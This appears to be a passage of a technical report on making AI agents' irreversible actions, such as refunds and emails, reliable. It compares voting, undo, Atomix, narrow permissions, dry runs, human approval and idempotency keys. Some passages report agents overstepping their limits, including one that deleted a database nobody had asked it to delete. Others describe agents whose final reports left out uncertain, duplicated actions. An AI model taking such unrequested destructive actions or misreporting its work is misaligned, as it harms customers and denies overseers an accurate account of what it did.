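The measured correlation between different families of models was about 0.08, for which the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million steps. That is 12 times lower than the rate for a single model, but over 1,000 times higher than the reported rate of 3.4 per million. The paper's claim that the method can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. Solving the formula correctly for the reported rate gives a limit of about 0.00005 with 13 voters.

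Voting fails when every voter reads the same wrong or incomplete description. Suppose five models vote on the refund for the $40 kettle. The description of `issue_refund` doesn't mention cents, so all five propose an amount of 40, and the customer gets 40 cents. The system adds voters only when they disagree, so this unanimous vote triggers no further check. More voters wouldn't help anyway, because they would read the same description. An average correlation of 0.08 doesn't rule out such cases, since the correlation may be close to 0 on most steps and 1 on the few with a misleading description. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the voters share.

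A check based on different information would help more than voting. For example, the agent could issue a trial refund in a test copy of the shop and then inspect the payment record. The models also have to vote on the proposed call before the agent sends it, because five models that each called `issue_refund` could pay the customer five times. If the refund then times out, another vote can't establish whether the money moved, since every model receives the same timeout.

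### Undo, checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can restore the agent to, sometimes along with its files. Restoring one works well when a coding agent has damaged its own working copy, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. The restored agent may even repeat a payment, because its memory no longer includes the first one.

In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, a model rated restoring the agent's own state as enough in 35. It classified 56 as failures of a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The model used only records of the runs, and nobody actually restored the agents.

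A compensating action is meant to offset an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel booking. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described sagas, sequences of steps, each with a compensating action that the system can run if a later step fails. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this approach to planning by several LLM agents.

Compensation doesn't restore the original situation. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the customer has been without the money in the meantime and may have missed another payment because of it. Any emails about the second charge have also gone out. Li counted such cases as duplicates in the LIMBO experiment because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A double refund is even harder to reverse, because the shop has to charge the customer $40 again and the card may have expired. The compensating call can also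 time out, which leaves the agent with a second unknown outcome.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) contains little evidence about undo. Its main comparison excludes checkpoints, because the researchers couldn't take snapshots of remote payment services, and compensating actions, because the agents had no prepared reverse actions. The researchers did test a journal that records each call on the agent's side. After lost replies, two small Llama models recovered in 43.9% of runs with the journal and 42.8% with plain retries. The journal recorded that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the service had carried it out.

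The benchmark also tested operations that failed halfway, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks. No run recovered with plain retries, idempotency keys or the journal. With checking before retrying, 25.9% of runs recovered, all on one task, where the agent could see that a new version of a cloud service already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. On another task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the harness had no way to remove it. Checking is therefore not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair what it finds.

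### Holding back actions that nobody can undo

*Atomix* takes a different approach and delays an irreversible action until the steps around it have succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the customer. Their program treats the steps according to whether anyone can reverse them:

1. It makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them later.
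2. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. If every booking succeeds and no earlier work on the same records is still running, it sends the email.
4. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

The researchers tested this with workflows that ended with sending an email. In 500 trials, something went wrong and the email should not have gone out.

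| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All these methods delivered the email in another 500 trials where it should have been sent. Two older techniques also sent no wrong emails, but needed more code for each tool. The third row shows how much Atomix depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

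Atomix's advantage was smaller in a test of ordinary task success. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench while 30% of its calls failed in some way. It finished 17 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoints, and at most two with each of the other six methods. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, and they describe the fault rate as a stress setting.

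In the shop, Atomix could hold the confirmation email until the refund went through. "Refund accepted" isn't enough evidence that it did, but Atomix allows a custom check before release, which could look up the payment. Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions both happen or both fail. If it releases the refund and the email service then fails, the customer gets the refund but no email. If the refund times out on release, the shop still doesn't know whether the customer was paid.

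### Narrow permissions and dry runs

Permissions limit the harm an agent can do even when it misunderstands a tool. The shop could let the agent's account issue refunds only for orders that belong to the customer in the conversation, and block it from changing bank details. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". They add that the agent must not be able to waive these limits.

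This is an engineering argument, not a trial result, but the accident reports support it. Excessive permissions contributed to three of the four accidents in the previous section.

Permissions don't prevent mistakes that stay within the permitted limits. The kettle was part of a larger order, so if the payment service only limits refunds to the value of the whole order, it may accept two refunds of $40. A limit for each item would stop the second refund, provided the service checks it against an up-to-date record of refunds.

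A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. For the kettle refund, the preview might read "Refund $0.40 to the card ending 1234", which would expose the mistake about cents. But a preview can't predict a timeout, and the situation may change before the real call. Developers also need to check that the preview itself changes nothing. The agent that emptied a website's database had run a command that sounded as if it would only make a comparison.

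None of the trials above measured how many errors dry runs or narrow permissions prevent, so the size of their benefit is unknown.

### Human approval

The harness can also pause before an irreversible call and ask a person to approve it. This would probably have saved the PocketOS database, because nobody had requested a deletion and the command was called `volumeDelete`. Approval would have been less useful if the agent had been asked to delete a test volume and had supplied the wrong identifier, because the reviewer would have seen only that string of letters and digits.

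Reviewers may also start approving tool calls by habit. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the conditions that affect whether a technical failure does harm. They don't report how common it is, and none of the experiments described so far measured how often people approve faulty tool calls.

When few requests are bad, a reviewer may start approving them out of habit. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and 14 are duplicates, a reviewer who must approve every refund sees one bad request in about 700. After hundreds of correct requests, the reviewer could easily stop reading them. If the harness instead sends the reviewer only the 50 refunds with an unknown outcome, and the 14 duplicates are among them, more than one in four needs action. The reviewer also has time to look up the payment for each one.

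Li's results offer some support for asking a person only about uncertain cases. When a request was still pending after a timeout, agents that never retried it had duplicates in 1% of 84 runs. Not retrying therefore prevents most of the harm, but a person still has to check whether the customer got the money.

The harness has to select these cases by recording every timeout and server error on a write. It can't rely on the agent's final report, because most agents that duplicated an action in LIMBO listed nothing as uncertain.

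### Watching for changes and testing before release

The harness can detect interface drift by saving a copy of every tool definition and comparing it with the current one at the start of each run. For example, if the definition of `issue_refund` has changed, the harness can block refunds until someone has rerun the relevant tests.

This comparison misses a service's switch from dollars to cents if the definition stays the same. Issuing a refund in a test account each day and checking the amount paid would catch the switch, provided the test account runs the same version of the service as live accounts. An alarm on the average refund might also catch it, because the average would fall to a hundredth of its usual value.

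Before release, the developer can also inject faults into a copy of the shop's tools. UndoBench shows how much a test without faults can miss. The two Llama models completed 83.5% of their tasks without faults. On the tasks they could complete, they succeeded in only 46.7% of runs when a reply got lost. Three tasks succeeded in every run without faults, but with plain retries, their success rate after a lost reply was 65% for a wire transfer, 40% for a subscription renewal and 0% for a contract renewal.

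The developer should test each operation that changes data separately. For a refund tool, useful cases are a request that never took effect, a refund whose reply was lost, a refund that goes through minutes later, and a request that the network delivers twice. The test has to count every payment, because the final balance could be correct even if the agent issued a second refund and later reversed it.

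Passing a few runs is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes no mistake in 300 independent runs of a test case, the developer can be about 95% confident that its error rate on that case is below 1%. An error rate just under 1% may still be too high for a shop that handles thousands of refunds a month if the tested fault is common. Tests also cover only the faults that someone thought to include.

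### Better models or better tools?

Some of these measures are meant to improve the agent's decisions, while others change the tools so that a bad decision does less harm. Which kind is more worthwhile depends on whether future models will stop making these mistakes.

There is good evidence that better models help. In LIMBO, GPT-4.1 duplicated an action in 83% of the runs in which an immediate check could have revealed what had happened, although it completed only part of the planned runs. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 21%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. In Bench2Robust, which covers general tool faults, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-235B did about equally well on a set of retail tasks when the tools worked (56.1% and 57.9%). With faults, the small model fell to 15.8% and the large one to 42.1%.

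Model size alone, however, does not reliably predict how well an agent handles service errors. In AgentRobustBench, the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 answered correctly after a service error in 38%, 50% and 38% of cases, respectively. These results cover one family of fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

The argument for changing tools is that there are faults no model can resolve, such as the double deliveries in LIMBO. Li also tested a hypothetical harness that could see requests still in progress, which no real harness can do. Even with this information, only 87% of runs finished without a duplicate, compared with 99% when every write accepted a key and the harness attached it. Nearly all of the hypothetical harness's duplicates came from double deliveries to tools without keys.

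UndoBench found a similar effect. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from a lost reply in 33% of cases when only some tools recognised idempotency keys, and in 97%, with no duplicates, when all tools did. With plain retries, they recovered in 21% of cases. The harness resent failed calls automatically, so the low figures don't show what the models would have done if they had decided whether to resend them.

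Li concludes that the best remedy measured was "a contract that makes repetition harmless", and proposes that protocols such as MCP add a standard key argument, a way to check every write, and stated limits on delays. The conclusion holds for repeated actions, because the proof that checking can't guarantee a single refund doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A better model can still avoid many duplicates by asking for help, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, but then a person has to do some of the work.

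Better tools don't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads the customer's message and refunds the wrong order, an idempotency key only ensures that the wrong refund happens once. Most of the failures in MCP-Atlas, the test on 36 live servers, were mistakes of this kind, such as misunderstanding the task or stopping too early. A company that can make only one change should first check which failures it sees most. Keys are the better choice if these are duplicate payments after timeouts, and a stronger model is better if they are refunds for the wrong order.

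### What 50 uncertain refunds cost

Suppose the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, and 0.5% of them, or 50, end with an unknown outcome. If the agent repeats 28% of those, the shop pays 14 duplicate refunds. If keys lower that rate to 4%, it pays two.

The 0.5% is an assumption. The other two rates are averages from Li's simulation, taken over several kinds of fault and many kinds of write operation. LIMBO's own refund tool was safe to repeat, so the 28% comes from other actions, such as charges, posts and emails.

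To compare the costs, assume also that:

- each double refund loses the shop $40, which it never recovers;
- a reviewer earns $30 an hour, takes ten minutes per case and makes no mistakes;
- adding keys costs $4,000 in engineering time, with no upkeep.

| Choice | Initial cost | Double refunds a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 14 | $560 |
| Review all 50 cases before any retry | $0 | 0 | $250 |
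| Add keys | $4,000 | 2 | $80 |

Keys save $480 a month compared with doing nothing, which covers their initial cost in a little over eight months. The saving is only $170 a month compared with review, so covering that cost takes about two years. A small shop might reasonably start with review.

Higher volume favors keys. At 100,000 refunds a month, the monthly cost is $2,500 for review and $800 for the duplicates that remain with keys, so the savings cover the cost of adding keys in less than three months. The payback is also that fast at the original volume if the payment provider already accepts keys and the change costs only $400.

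The type of fault matters even more. If all 50 cases were lost replies and the agent used one of the strongest models in LIMBO, the duplicate rate would be about 0.5%, or one double refund every four months. Neither keys nor review would then be worth the money just to prevent duplicates. If all 50 were requests that went through late, the rate would be 56%, or 28 double refunds a month. The shop can find out which fault is causing its timeouts by logging every timeout for a few weeks and comparing the log with its payment records. This would also reveal requests the network delivered twice, which a review of the 50 uncertain cases would miss.
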